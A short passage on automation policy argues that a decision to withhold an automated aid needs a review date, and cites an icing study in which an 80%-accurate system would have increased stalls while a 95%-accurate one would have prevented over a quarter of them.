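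A decision to withhold automation also needs a review date, because a later version may be accurate enough to help. In the icing study, a system that was right 80% of the time would have increased stalls, but one that was right 95% of the time would have prevented more than a quarter of them.
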